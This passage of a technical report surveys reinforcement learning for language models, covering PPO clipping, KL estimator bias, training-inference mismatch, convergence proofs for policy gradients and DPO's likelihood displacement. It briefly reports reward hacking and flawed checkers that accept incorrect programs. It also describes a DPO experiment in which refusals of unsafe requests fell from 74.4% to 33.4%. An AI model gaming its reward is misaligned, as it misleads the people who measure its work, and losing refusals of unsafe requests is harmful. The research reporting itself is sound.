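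PPO's designers meant clipping to keep the new policy close to the old one, but it can't always do that. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026) points out that every ratio of new to old probability is 1 at the first step, so nothing gets clipped. If that step is large, the new policy ends up far from the old one, and clipping can't bring it back. Lambert notes that with only one step per batch, clipping never activates. PPO is then an ordinary policy gradient with a critic, which is closer to what theorists analyze.

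Clipping also treats rare and common tokens differently. With ε = 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before its gradient disappears. A token with probability 0.9 has no effective upper limit, because its limit would be 1.08. The DAPO team found that this difference contributed to entropy collapse. They raised the upper limit on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28, left the lower limit at 0.8, and the model's outputs became more varied again.

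The Chinese company MiniMax went further. In the ablations for its own reasoning model, *MiniMax-M1* (2025) identifies clipping as the main cause of degraded learning. Its replacement, CISPO, maximizes

min(ρ, cap) · A · log π_θ(token | text so far)

and treats the first factor as a fixed number. A token whose ratio passes the cap keeps contributing, with a limited weight, instead of dropping out. This is REINFORCE with a truncated correction for old samples. Khatri and colleagues found that CISPO reached a substantially higher pass rate than DAPO's clipped loss when they changed only the loss. It was also less sensitive to the choice of cap.

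### KL penalties with the wrong gradient

An exact KL divergence requires a sum over all possible responses, so developers estimate it from samples. GRPO's usual estimator, called K3, is

u − log u − 1, where u = π_ref / π_θ

K3 is never negative, and its average over tokens from the current policy equals the KL divergence. But GRPO uses K3 in the loss and so differentiates it. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that the resulting gradient is biased, meaning that its average is not the gradient of the KL divergence.

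Suppose the reference policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the current policy gives it 0.001, so u is 500. The correct gradient multiplies ∇ log π_θ by log(π_θ/π_ref), which is −6.2. Differentiating K3 instead gives the factor 1 − u, which is −499. When such a token does get sampled, the penalty pushes its probability back up about 80 times too strongly. Close to the reference policy, the error is negligible. At u = 1.1, for example, the two factors are −0.095 and −0.1.

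The differentiated formula omits the effect of changing the policy on which tokens it samples. DeepSeek restored this effect in V3.2 by multiplying the estimate by π_θ/π_old. In the example, this adds K3's own value, 492.8, to −499, which gives the correct −6.2. DeepSeek reports that the uncorrected estimator produced noisy updates that accumulated and made training unstable. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) instead uses half the squared log-ratio, whose gradient is also correct, and finds it the most robust of three estimators on Sudoku puzzles. Neither fix is exact for whole responses when the samples come from an older policy.

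Many developers avoid the problem by dropping the penalty. Liu and colleagues argue that the penalty is meant to keep the policy where a learned reward model is accurate, so training with a rule-based checker doesn't need it. This assumes that the checker is sound, which isn't the case when incorrect programs can pass the tests. DAPO's team dropped the penalty because a model that learns to reason at length must move far from its starting point. Ettinger and colleagues found that removing the penalty neither destabilized Olmo 3's training nor led to over-optimization. DeepSeek varies the penalty's strength by domain and found that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics.

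The main recipes differ on nearly every term of the objective:

| Recipe | Advantage divided by | Loss averaged over | Clipping | KL term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, usual form | Group's standard deviation | Each response | Same limit up and down | K3 |
| Dr. GRPO | Nothing | A fixed length | Same limit up and down | None |
| DAPO | Group's standard deviation | All tokens in a group | Higher upper limit | None |
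| Olmo 3 | Nothing | All tokens in a batch | Higher upper limit | None |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Nothing | Each response | Same limit up and down | Corrected K3, strength varies |
| ScaleRL (Khatri and colleagues) | Batch's standard deviation | All tokens in a group | Capped weight (CISPO) | None |

### Two programs, two policies

Even a developer who takes one step per batch may not be training on-policy. An inference engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, generates the responses, and a separate training engine, such as FSDP or Megatron, computes the gradients. Both load the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders and at different precision, so rounding leads them to assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

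*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared the two sets of probabilities batch by batch while training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. At some positions, the engines even assigned the highest probability to different tokens. To measure the effect of such differences, Khatri and colleagues computed the last layer in 32-bit precision in both engines, and the estimated ceiling on the pass rate rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

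Small differences add up over long answers. If the two probabilities differ by about 1% per token, in random directions, then the probabilities of a 10,000-token answer typically differ by a factor of almost 3. Olmo 3's reasoning models averaged more than 10,000 tokens per answer during training.

Rounding is only one source of mismatch. Many developers sample only from the most likely tokens, a method called top-p sampling. If the excluded tokens have a total probability of 10%, a token to which the model assigns 45% is drawn with probability 50%. Some systems convert responses to text and then back to tokens, which can produce different tokens from the ones sampled. In mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, the two engines may select different weights for the same input.

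In asynchronous training, the sampler lags behind the policy being trained. CUA-Gym's large runs allowed a lag of up to four versions, and Khatri and colleagues got the best results with a limit of eight steps. Olmo 3's sampler loads new weights mid-response, which contributed to a speedup of up to four times. Such a response comes from more than one policy, so its probability under "the old policy" has no exact meaning.

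### Removing, correcting or accepting the mismatch

Some fixes remove the mismatch at its source. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) matches each source with a remedy. For rounding, the remedies include software whose results don't depend on how requests are batched, and the FP16 number format, which rounds more finely than the usual BF16. The sampler can also pass its tokens directly to the trainer, so that the text isn't split differently. DeepSeek records which experts the sampler used and which tokens it excluded, then imposes the same choices during training. It found that reusing the sampler's experts was crucial for stability. *QaRL* (2026) aligns training with samplers that run at very low precision.

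Other fixes leave the mismatch in place and reweight or discard samples. Truncated importance sampling, which Olmo 3 uses, multiplies each token's loss by the ratio of the training engine's probability to the inference engine's, up to a cap. Another method rejects samples whose ratio is too large. DeepSeek discards whole responses that have negative advantages and have become too unlikely under the current policy, on the intuition that outdated mistakes can mislead the model.

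None of these corrections fully restores the policy gradient. As *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the ratio for one token corrects for the probability of choosing that token but not for the probability of reaching the text before it. Multiplying the ratios over the whole response would correct for both, but over thousands of tokens the product varies so much that a few responses can dominate a batch. Caps limit this variation but introduce bias. The bias also changes during training, because the part due to lag grows with the size of the updates while the part due to rounding stays roughly constant.

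Ritter and colleagues accept the mismatch and change the objective. They treat the sampler's policy as the reference in a KL-regularized problem and train on the squared error

(β · log(π_θ(y|x) / π_sampler(y|x)) − r(x, y) + V(x))²

where V(x) is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over the group. This resembles Kimi K2's loss, except that V estimates β log Z, for which Kimi K2 substitutes the average reward. With an exact V, the KL-regularized optimum minimizes the loss whichever policy wrote the responses, so the method needs no ratio correction. It beat GRPO with importance sampling on three math competitions. On coding problems, it matched a model trained with a modified GRPO while using about a third as many generated responses, with lags as long as 400 gradient steps. The derivation is one of the few in this area that allows for samples from an outdated policy from the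 start.

Guarantees of steady improvement also face a subtler problem. In *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*, Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) observe that users interact with the inference engine's policy, while the usual objective improves the training engine's. Suppose both policies solve 60% of problems, and an update raises the training policy to 60.5% but leaves the inference policy one percentage point below it, at 59.5%. The update has then made the deployed policy worse. Liang and colleagues load each updated model into the inference engine, estimate the gap and undo the update if it looks harmful. This gave the best average results on two Qwen models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They tested it with 8-bit sampling, which makes the mismatch unusually large, so the benefit may be smaller at ordinary precision.

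### How much the details matter

A similar gap between PPO's rationale and its behavior was known before PPO was widely used on language models. PPO's predecessor, TRPO, explicitly limits the KL divergence of each update, and PPO's clipping was meant as a simpler substitute. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) examined "code-level optimizations", changes that appear only in code or as minor details in papers. It found that these accounted for most of PPO's advantage over TRPO and fundamentally changed how the algorithms behaved. A companion paper, *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues), found that gradient estimates correlated poorly with the true gradient and that critics failed to fit the true value function.

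Khatri and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether this holds for language models. They describe each training run by a curve:

gain so far = final gain / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the computing time spent, C_mid is the time at which the run has made half its gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. Fitting this curve separates changes that raise the ceiling from those that only help a run reach it sooner. The paper also combines the best choices into one recipe, ScaleRL, and then reverses one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each.

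Most reversals barely changed the ceiling but made training less efficient. For example, going back to DAPO's loss lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77, so a run with the same C_mid would need about 16% more computing time to reach 90% of its final gain. Using 32-bit precision in the last layer had raised the ceiling by 0.09 in the simpler baseline, but it made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model within ScaleRL. It helped again in a larger mixture-of-experts model. Three repeated runs gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other, so the 0.09 gain is unlikely to be noise.

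Engstrom and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds in part for language models. Details outside the stated objective can matter as much as the choice of loss function, but a well-built recipe still works when almost any one of them is removed. How much a detail matters depends on the others, which may be why ignoring cut-off answers helped DAPO but not Olmo 3. Small-scale comparisons can also mislead, because some methods that do better early on level off at lower performance. Khatri and colleagues measured pass rates, mainly in mathematics, and did not compare their updates with the true policy gradient, so language-model training may or may not have the poor gradient estimates that Ilyas and colleagues found.

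## What is proved about policy gradients that start from a pretrained model

Even computing the policy gradient exactly would not guarantee reaching a good policy in a reasonable time. The expected reward is not a concave function of a softmax policy's parameters, so gradient ascent can become very slow while the policy is still far from the best one. How long training takes depends on where it starts, and language models start from a base model that already does many things well.

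Older convergence theorems give little guidance about such a start. Agarwal and colleagues proved in 2021 that policy gradients on softmax policies eventually converge, without bounding how long that takes. Mei and colleagues had given a rate in 2020, but it depends on the lowest probability that the best response has at any point during training. That number is easy to control if training starts from a uniform policy, which for 100-token responses would mean a probability of 10⁻⁴⁷⁰ each. Both analyses rely on an inequality of this form:

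shortfall in reward ≤ constant × (1 / π(best response)) × size of the gradient

A tiny gradient can mean either that the policy is nearly optimal or that it has almost stopped producing the best response. Huang and colleagues point out that these theorems don't rule out the second case, even when the base model is good.

### How rising reward can bury the best response

Huang and colleagues prove that the bad case can happen, using an example with a single prompt and a separate parameter for each response. Suppose the goal is to come within 0.001 of the highest possible reward. One response has a reward of 1, a runner-up has 0.997, and 1,000 others have 0. The base model gives the best response a probability of 1/6, the runner-up 1/3, and the other 1,000 a total of 1/2. Response coverage is 6, so anyone who can score samples will find the best response after about six tries.

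At the start, REINFORCE's push on each response's parameter, computed as in the wine stain example, is +0.083 for the best response, +0.166 for the runner-up and −0.00025 for each worthless response. The runner-up's parameter grows fastest because the runner-up is more common than the best response, and this growth lowers the probability of every other response, including the best one. By the time the worthless responses have fallen from 50% of the total probability to 1%, the best response has fallen from 17% to about 0.7%, and the runner-up has risen to 98%. Over the same period, the average reward rises from 0.50 to 0.99.

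The best response's advantage of 0.003 matters only once the worthless responses have nearly vanished. By then the best response's probability is also close to zero, and the gradient that raises it has shrunk with it, so training can recover only in very small steps. Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse. Their proof uses exact gradients and no two responses share a parameter, so neither noise nor interference between responses causes the collapse.

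A KL penalty that pulls the policy toward the base model does not prevent the collapse. If the penalty is strong, the best policy under the penalized objective falls too far short of the highest reward. For that policy to come within ε of the highest reward in this example, the penalty coefficient β can be at most about 2.2ε, and a penalty that weak has a strong effect only after the best response has become exponentially rare.

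The theorem gives these minimum numbers of gradient steps, at the largest learning rate it covers:

| Accuracy required (ε) | Runner-up's shortfall (3ε) | Steps with a KL penalty | Steps without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 1 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 680 | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 6 × 10¹⁰ | 9 × 10²⁶⁹ |

A developer who stopped at the plateau in the middle row would give up 0.3% of the reward, so the theorem matters only when small differences in reward matter. The delay is shorter when the gap between the best response's reward and the runner-up's is larger. In an illustration meant to make the collapse easier to see, Huang and colleagues set the runner-up's reward to 0.8 and the best response's initial probability to 1/16. REINFORCE then took 7,364 steps to reach a reward of 0.99.

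The example also needs graded rewards. With pass-or-fail rewards, the average reward on a prompt is the probability of a best response, so the two can't move in opposite directions. Collapse could then occur only between prompts, when the shared network improves on some and loses its ability on others. The theorem doesn't address that case because it has only one prompt. The theorem's setting is closer to training on a reward model or a rubric than to training on math problems with checkable answers.

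### Moving the reference policy

The remedy that Huang and colleagues analyze is a reference reset. Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of each round, the current policy becomes the new reference, and the algorithm then maximizes reward minus a strong KL penalty for leaving it. They call this scheme approximate policy mirror descent. If the algorithm solves each round exactly, the policy after t rounds is

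π_t(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) · exp(t · r(x, y)/β)

In the wine stain example, with β = 1, the three answers develop as follows:

| Rounds | Vague | Passable | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| 1 | 40% | 39% | 21% |
| 2 | 13% | 35% | 52% |
| 3 | 3% | 19% | 78% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 8.4% | 91.2% |

Four rounds at β = 1 end at the same policy as one round at β = 0.25. Each round multiplies the best answer's probability by a larger factor than any other answer's, so the best answer becomes more likely every round. But with REINFORCE on a single weakly penalized objective, the best answer's probability may collapse before it rises.

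With exact rounds, the shortfall in reward after t rounds is at most β · log(C)/t, where C is the base model's response coverage. Because this bound grows only logarithmically with C, a base model that needs a million samples to find a best response requires less than eight times as many rounds as one that needs six samples.

No real algorithm solves a round exactly, and the errors could build up. Huang and colleagues prove that the same rate holds, with log(2C) in place of log(C), if every round ends close enough to its exact solution. Under that condition, on most prompts, the policy produces a best response at least half as often as the base model did throughout training. But the tolerance is strict. For C = 6, β = 1 and a target of 0.01, the theorem requires 249 rounds, each ending within a KL divergence of about 6 × 10⁻⁹ of the exact solution, and "most prompts" means at least 80%.

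A strong penalty also makes each round easier to solve. The objective still isn't concave, but the policy can't move far from its reference within a round, so the counterpart of the factor 1/π(best response) in the older inequality is bounded. Huang and colleagues can therefore count the gradient steps and samples for particular algorithms. The table shows how these counts grow with C and the required accuracy ε, omitting logarithms and the scale of the rewards. The number of features is d.

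| Algorithm | Gradient steps | Sampled responses |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, fixed reference or none | Exponential in 1/√ε on the example above | Not applicable (exact gradients) |
| PPO-NoClip: reused samples, KL penalty, resets | C/ε³ | C · d/ε³ |
| PPO-Lite: the same with clipping | Not bounded in general | C · log(number of policies)/ε³ |
| KimiPO: squared error, average reward as baseline | C^(5/4)/ε^(7/2) | C^(5/4) · d/ε^(7/2) |
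| KimiPO-Norm: squared error, estimated β log Z as baseline | C/ε³ | C^(3/2) · d/ε⁴ |
| Rebel-OnPolicy: squared error on pairs of responses | C/ε³ | C/ε³ |

These are the first proofs that such algorithms reach the best policy in a number of gradient steps polynomial in the base model's coverage. The bounds are too loose to use for planning a training run. With C = 6 and ε = 0.01, C/ε³ is six million gradient steps, before including any constants.

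In this analysis, PPO's KL penalty and clipping serve different purposes, though practitioners often treat them as substitutes. The KL penalty makes the optimization tractable. Clipping reduces the number of samples needed by limiting how much a few responses with extreme probability ratios can distort the estimate from a finite batch. Huang and colleagues leave open whether clipping alone can prevent collapse, and many current recipes, including DAPO, rely on clipping alone. In their theorem, the strength of the KL penalty, β, determines the clipping limits, and a stronger penalty requires tighter limits, so a developer who changes one should retune the other.

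Kimi K2's loss needs no added penalty because the policy that generated the responses is already in the denominator of its log-ratio. The reference policy therefore resets with each new batch. Using the average reward in place of β log Z biases the result toward the old policy. Correcting this bias requires a stronger penalty and therefore more rounds, which adds the extra factor of 1/√ε to KimiPO's step count. But the average reward also makes KimiPO's objective convex under the theorem's assumptions.

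### What the proofs leave out

The step counts hold when the policy is softmax-linear on frozen features and the reward is a weighted sum of those same features plus a constant for each prompt. Huang and colleagues show that this reward condition holds exactly when every round's solution lies within the policy class, so they can't simply drop it. The condition is strong. For a math problem, it means that some fixed weighting of the base model's features already separates every correct solution from every incorrect one, so training only has to make the model produce the correct ones.

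The analysis also assumes plain gradient steps on a full batch, while Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with the Muon optimizer. It uses raw rewards and clips the probability ratio of a whole response, whereas PPO and GRPO clip token by token. It covers only a single response to a single prompt, which excludes agents. PPO-Lite's general guarantee assumes that some method solves the clipped problem in each round.

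Training in practice also departs from the scheme itself. Huang and colleagues note that many recipes take only one to four gradient steps per batch, too few to solve a round in the theorem's sense. DeepSeek-R1's training periodically reset the reference, so the theorems cover its recipe in outline. They don't cover InstructGPT, which kept the reference fixed, or DAPO and Olmo 3, which used no penalty.

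### The base-model barrier

All these guarantees are useless if the base model almost never succeeds, because C is then enormous. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, study such prompts. In their model, a response has N tokens with k choices each, and exactly one response to each prompt is correct. The policy is again linear in frozen features. Under the best weighting of those features, the correct next token scores at least γ higher than every alternative.

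Their learner samples a response from the current policy. If it is wrong, the learner draws more, partly from the base model and partly at random, until one is right or a limit runs out. It then takes a gradient step on the correct response. On prompts where the base model has a probability of at least α of being right, the number of times the learner must check an answer to bring its error down to ε is about

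(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

In the worst case, no algorithm that uses only final rewards can do much better. For the error over all prompts, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu replace α with the likelihood quantile, the chance of success that the base model falls below on only a fraction ε of prompts. This measure is less sensitive to very hard prompts than Huang and colleagues' response coverage, which a single prompt can make extremely large if the base model has almost no chance of solving it.

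Suppose the base model has at least a 5% chance of answering correctly on 90% of prompts and is no better than random on the rest. With γ = 0.1, getting the error down to roughly 10% takes about 3,000 checks. Getting it down to 5% requires succeeding on some of the remaining 10% of prompts, which takes more than 10¹⁹² checks if responses have 128 tokens with 32 choices each.

Better pretraining does not generally remove this barrier. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that with too few labeled examples, any pretraining method can leave the hardest share of prompts at chance level. With enough examples to avoid this, ordinary supervised training alone achieves about the error that reinforcement learning was supposed to reach.

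The barrier is much lower with process rewards, which judge a response while it is still incomplete. An outcome reward is like a combination lock with 128 dials of 32 settings each that opens only when every dial is right. A process reward adds a click after each correct dial, so 128 × 32 = 4,096 tries are enough. The bound for process rewards contains N · k instead of the k^N in the bound for outcome rewards. With process rewards, the base model only has to be reasonably good at choosing the next token when the answer so far is correct.

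An experiment compared training with outcome rewards and training with process rewards on a synthetic task with 32 groups of prompts. For four of the groups, the base model's chance of a correct response was below 10⁻¹². Training with outcome rewards sampled about four million responses in total and made no progress on those four groups, while process rewards raised the success rate.

Two features of the theoretical model exaggerate the barrier. A real checker accepts any text that ends in the right answer, so the chance of success by luck is far above k^(−N). The lower bound also applies to the least helpful features, whereas in a real network, training on problems it sometimes solves may improve it on problems it never solves. Huang and colleagues cite theoretical work in which training on a mixture of difficulties has this effect. The benefit of process rewards is just as idealized, since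 it requires a perfect verdict on every partial answer. Developers would have to train such a judge on data, which would introduce the errors that come with learned rewards.

### New abilities or sharper old ones

Experimenters have debated whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. The usual measure is Pass@N, the share of problems a model solves at least once in N attempts. If training only makes existing abilities more reliable, Pass@1 should rise while Pass@N for large N stays flat or falls.

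Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that base models overtook their trained versions once both had many attempts. Karan and Du (2026) matched or beat reinforcement learning without any training, by sampling from a sharpened version of the base model's own distribution. But the 2025 paper ProRL reported that unusually long training runs broadened the range of problems a model could solve.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found both patterns in the same models. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT with GRPO on 48,000 math problems. Training most often raised Pass@1 and lowered Pass@1024, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a puzzle the base model rarely solved, training raised Qwen's Pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its Pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training data reversed the direction of the change on a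 coding benchmark.

On 240 questions with 16 responses each, the Qwen model used an average of 3.24 distinct methods per question before training and 2.66 after, which looks like sharpening. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses to that question. This is weaker evidence of novelty than it sounds, because a method that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 samples.

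Pass@1024 can mislead in a similar way. If training raises the chance of solving a problem from 0.01% to 0.1%, Pass@1024 rises from 10% to 64%, which looks like a new ability although the model could already solve the problem. If training instead raises the chance from 50% to 100% on one problem and lowers it from 1% to zero on another, the average Pass@1 nearly doubles while the average Pass@1024 halves. Pass@1024 also counts lucky guesses. If a contest's answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, random guessing gets 64% of problems right within 1,024 attempts.

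Cheng and colleagues use one mechanism to explain how coverage can grow or shrink without the model learning any new strategies. In their mathematical model, a policy first picks a strategy and then carries it out, and training shifts probability toward strategies that work on the training problems. Test problems become easier if they need a strategy that was rare but gains probability, and may become unsolvable if they need one that loses it.

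*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) offers a reason why sharpening is so common. In two models with about 3 billion parameters, the internal features of unrelated texts pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity above 0.6. As a result, when training rewards a token in one context, part of the update raises that token's probability in other contexts. The model sampled the token from its own distribution, so rewarding it tends to strengthen preferences the model already had. This argument applies to responses with positive rewards. Under GRPO, below-average responses have negative weights, which push the other way.

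The evidence favors sharpening as the main effect of short training runs. It doesn't establish a fixed limit on what training can achieve, because a softmax policy gives every response some probability, and whether an ability looks rare or missing depends on how many samples the experimenter draws. The theorems use a more useful measure, the number of samples the base model needs before it succeeds.

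### Which predictions have met real models

Reference resets were in use before Huang and colleagues explained them. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), ProRL used resets because, after a few hundred steps, the penalty for distance from a fixed reference outweighs the reward and learning stalls.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes the same technique, which NVIDIA used while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours. NVIDIA reset the reference when scores on held-out problems fell or stopped improving. The clearest evidence that this helped comes from the second of eight runs, which used the same settings as the first. Scores had begun to fall at the end of the first run and rose again after the reset. But each reset also cleared the optimizer's internal state, which could have helped by itself, and later resets coincided with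 new data, changed rewards or more samples per prompt.

NVIDIA also used β = 0.0001 with rewards between 0 and 1, while the theorem for PPO-NoClip would set β to at least 1. At NVIDIA's value, solving a single round exactly would put practically all the probability on the best responses, so the penalty does not limit the policy to the small improvements the proof requires. The run shows that long, productive training can include resets, but it provides little evidence about coverage collapse.

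*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests this more closely. It compares resetting the reference with a schedule that keeps the original reference and divides β by the round number. If every round reached its optimum, both methods would produce the same sequence of policies, just as four rounds with resets at β = 1 would match one round at β = 0.25. The schedule beat a constant β, but resets did better than both, so the results must have depended on the path training took, not only on each round's optimum. More training steps between resets also helped, which fits Huang and colleagues' advice to solve each round more fully.

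The paper, however, attributes the advantage to resets keeping the policy near responses that the reward model scores accurately. Because the experiment used a learned reward, it can't distinguish this explanation from better optimization. Repeating the comparison with an exact checker would remove the reward model's errors.

No one has yet tested whether coverage collapse happens in language models. Huang and colleagues demonstrate it only in a simulated problem with 102 responses. The drop in Pass@1024 that Cheng and colleagues measured resembles it, but their math rewards depended on correctness, and the loss was spread across problems. Training recipes without a KL penalty, such as Olmo 3's, have worked, which suggests that collapse is either uncommon or mild enough to go unnoticed. To find it, someone would have to train on a graded reward, sample many responses at each checkpoint, and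 check whether the highest-scoring ones become rarer while the average score rises.

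## Direct Preference Optimization and its variants

PPO and GRPO approach the KL-regularized optimum by sampling responses and adjusting the policy. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy on a fixed set of comparisons, without sampling or a reward model. Its loss is derived from the exact solution of the KL-regularized objective.

### From the exact solution to a loss

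The exact solution gives each response the probability π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π_best(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The best policy therefore determines the reward, up to a shift that is the same for every response to a prompt, and this follows from algebra alone.

The next step assumes that raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels from the difference in rewards:

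P(A preferred to B) = σ(β log(π_best(A|x) / π_ref(A|x)) − β log(π_best(B|x) / π_ref(B|x)))

Here σ(z) is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). In the wine stain example at β = 1, the best policy gives the excellent answer 4.22 times as often as the reference policy does, and the vague answer 0.57 times as often. The logarithms of these ratios differ by 2, which is the difference between the two rewards, and σ(2) is 88%.

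The last step replaces the unknown π_best with the policy in training, π_θ. For each comparison in which a rater chose A over B, the loss is

−log σ(β log(π_θ(A|x) / π_ref(A|x)) − β log(π_θ(B|x) / π_ref(B|x)))

For DPO to reach π_best, three more assumptions must hold: some setting of the network's weights reproduces that policy (realizability), the comparisons are numerous and varied enough to identify it, and the optimizer finds the minimum. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that if all of this holds and a separate reward network could also represent the true reward, DPO and two-stage RLHF end at the same policy.

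DPO also takes few computing resources to run. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes computing the reference probabilities of all pairs once, before the first update, so that only one network has to stay in memory during training.

### How the preferred response can become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses each start with a probability of 10%, with β = 1. If training lowers these to 5% and 0.5%, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.10. The total probability of all other responses rises from 80% to 94.5%, and the loss doesn't depend on which of them gained.

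A tabular learner that trains on a single pair can't end up there. Each small gradient step raises the chosen response's log-probability in proportion to 1 − π(chosen) + π(rejected), which is always positive. The problem arises when responses share parameters. Suppose a model has three equally likely answers with 2, 3 and 6 bold headings, and a single weight on the number of headings. In the only training pair, the chosen answer has 3 headings and the rejected one has 2.

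| Weight | Loss | 2 headings (rejected) | 3 headings (chosen) | 6 headings (not in the data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 10% | 16% | 74% |
| 1 | 0.31 | 1.7% | 4.7% | 93.6% |

The pair trains the model to use more headings, and the answer with 6 headings has more of them than the chosen answer does. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly this experiment on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that used an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer. After DPO on pairs in which the chosen answer had 3 headings and the rejected answer had 2, the model averaged 81 and turned almost every word into a heading. Supervised fine-tuning on the answers with 3 headings instead lowered the average to 4.4.

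*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that, with ordinary preference data, the likelihoods of both chosen and rejected responses fell dramatically on both training and test prompts. It attributes this largely to how similar the two responses in a pair usually are. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) names this effect "likelihood displacement" and calls it benign when probability moves to equally good responses and catastrophic when it moves to responses with the opposite meaning. The catastrophic kind can occur with a single prompt and one-word answers. In a safety experiment, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals of unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%.

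For Llama 3, Meta added an ordinary fine-tuning term, −log π(chosen), to the DPO loss with a coefficient of 0.2, partly to keep the chosen responses from losing probability. In the example with headings, plain DPO drives the chosen answer's probability toward zero, whereas with Meta's coefficient it is 19% when training stops. Preventing any decline would take a coefficient of 0.75.

The added term has some theoretical support. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Zhihan Liu et al., 2024) derives a loss of this form by optimizing against the least favorable reward that fits the data, a kind of pessimism. In the paper's theorem, however, the term's weight shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. With a fixed coefficient, the term keeps pulling the policy toward the chosen responses, so even with unlimited data the result is no longer the KL-regularized optimum. Using the term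 also means assuming that the chosen responses are worth imitating.

### What the comparisons have to cover

If the comparisons in the wine stain example involve only the passable and the excellent answer, the DPO loss at β = 1 is at its minimum whenever the excellent answer is 0.54 times as likely as the passable one. The best policy meets this condition, giving the excellent answer 21% of the time and the passable one 39%. So does a policy that gives them 0.21% and 0.39% of the time and otherwise writes gibberish. With these data, the two policies have the same DPO loss.

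Two-stage RLHF would not choose the second policy, because it computes the KL penalty on the policy's own samples. If the reference policy produces that gibberish with probability 10⁻³⁰, a policy that almost always produces it incurs a penalty of about 69 points of reward. Training would favor the gibberish only if the reward model overrated it by roughly that much.

Song and colleagues prove that offline methods such as DPO need global coverage, while RLHF with online sampling needs only local coverage (of policies near the reference). They therefore propose a hybrid that keeps DPO's loss on the fixed comparisons and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh samples, which need no labels.

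Audrey Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, weaken the requirement without needing new samples. They replace log(π/π_ref) in the DPO loss with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref). Dividing the probabilities of both answers by 100 leaves the difference between their log-ratios unchanged but divides the difference between their ratios by 100. For the two policies above, the gap inside the loss was 1 in both cases and is now 3.67 for the first and 1.03 for the second, so the comparisons can distinguish them.

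The extra term corresponds to a chi-squared penalty, which grows with the probability ratio, while the KL penalty grows with the ratio's logarithm. If a response's reward is overestimated by 10 at β = 1, then, ignoring normalization, the KL-regularized solution multiplies the response's probability by about 22,000, and the solution with the combined penalty multiplies it by about 8. As a result, the data only have to cover the good policy the learner is trying to match. The guarantee assumes that the compared responses came from the reference policy. No developer whose pipeline appears in this report describes using the method.

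### Collecting new comparisons during training

Another way to meet the coverage requirement is to collect comparisons on the improving policy's responses. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) analyzes such a procedure for linear rewards. In each round, the main policy is the KL-regularized optimum for the current reward estimate. A second policy, the "enhancer", explores by picking responses whose features differ from the main policy's in directions that earlier comparisons have hardly tested, within a limit on how far it may deviate. Raters compare responses from the two policies, and the next round uses all the data collected so far.

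This can work without covering every response because only a limited number of comparisons can be highly uncertain. Xiong and colleagues measure a comparison's uncertainty with the same kind of formula that Zhu and colleagues use for their pessimistic deduction. A lemma they use implies that, with 4,096 features and a standard scaling that caps the uncertainty at 1, at most about 94,000 comparisons can have an uncertainty above one half. That is many labels, but the limit doesn't depend on the number of possible responses. For when new labels are unavailable, they also prove a guarantee for a pessimistic offline method and derive a DPO version of it.

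The experiments use a variant of the main policy as the enhancer, because nobody can search a language model's whole response space for the most uncertain answer. Starting from a 7-billion-parameter model, the iterative method beat offline DPO and reached a 34.8% win rate on AlpacaEval 2. The theorem's exact exploration rule remains untested at this scale, but the experiments support its main practical advice to keep collecting data.

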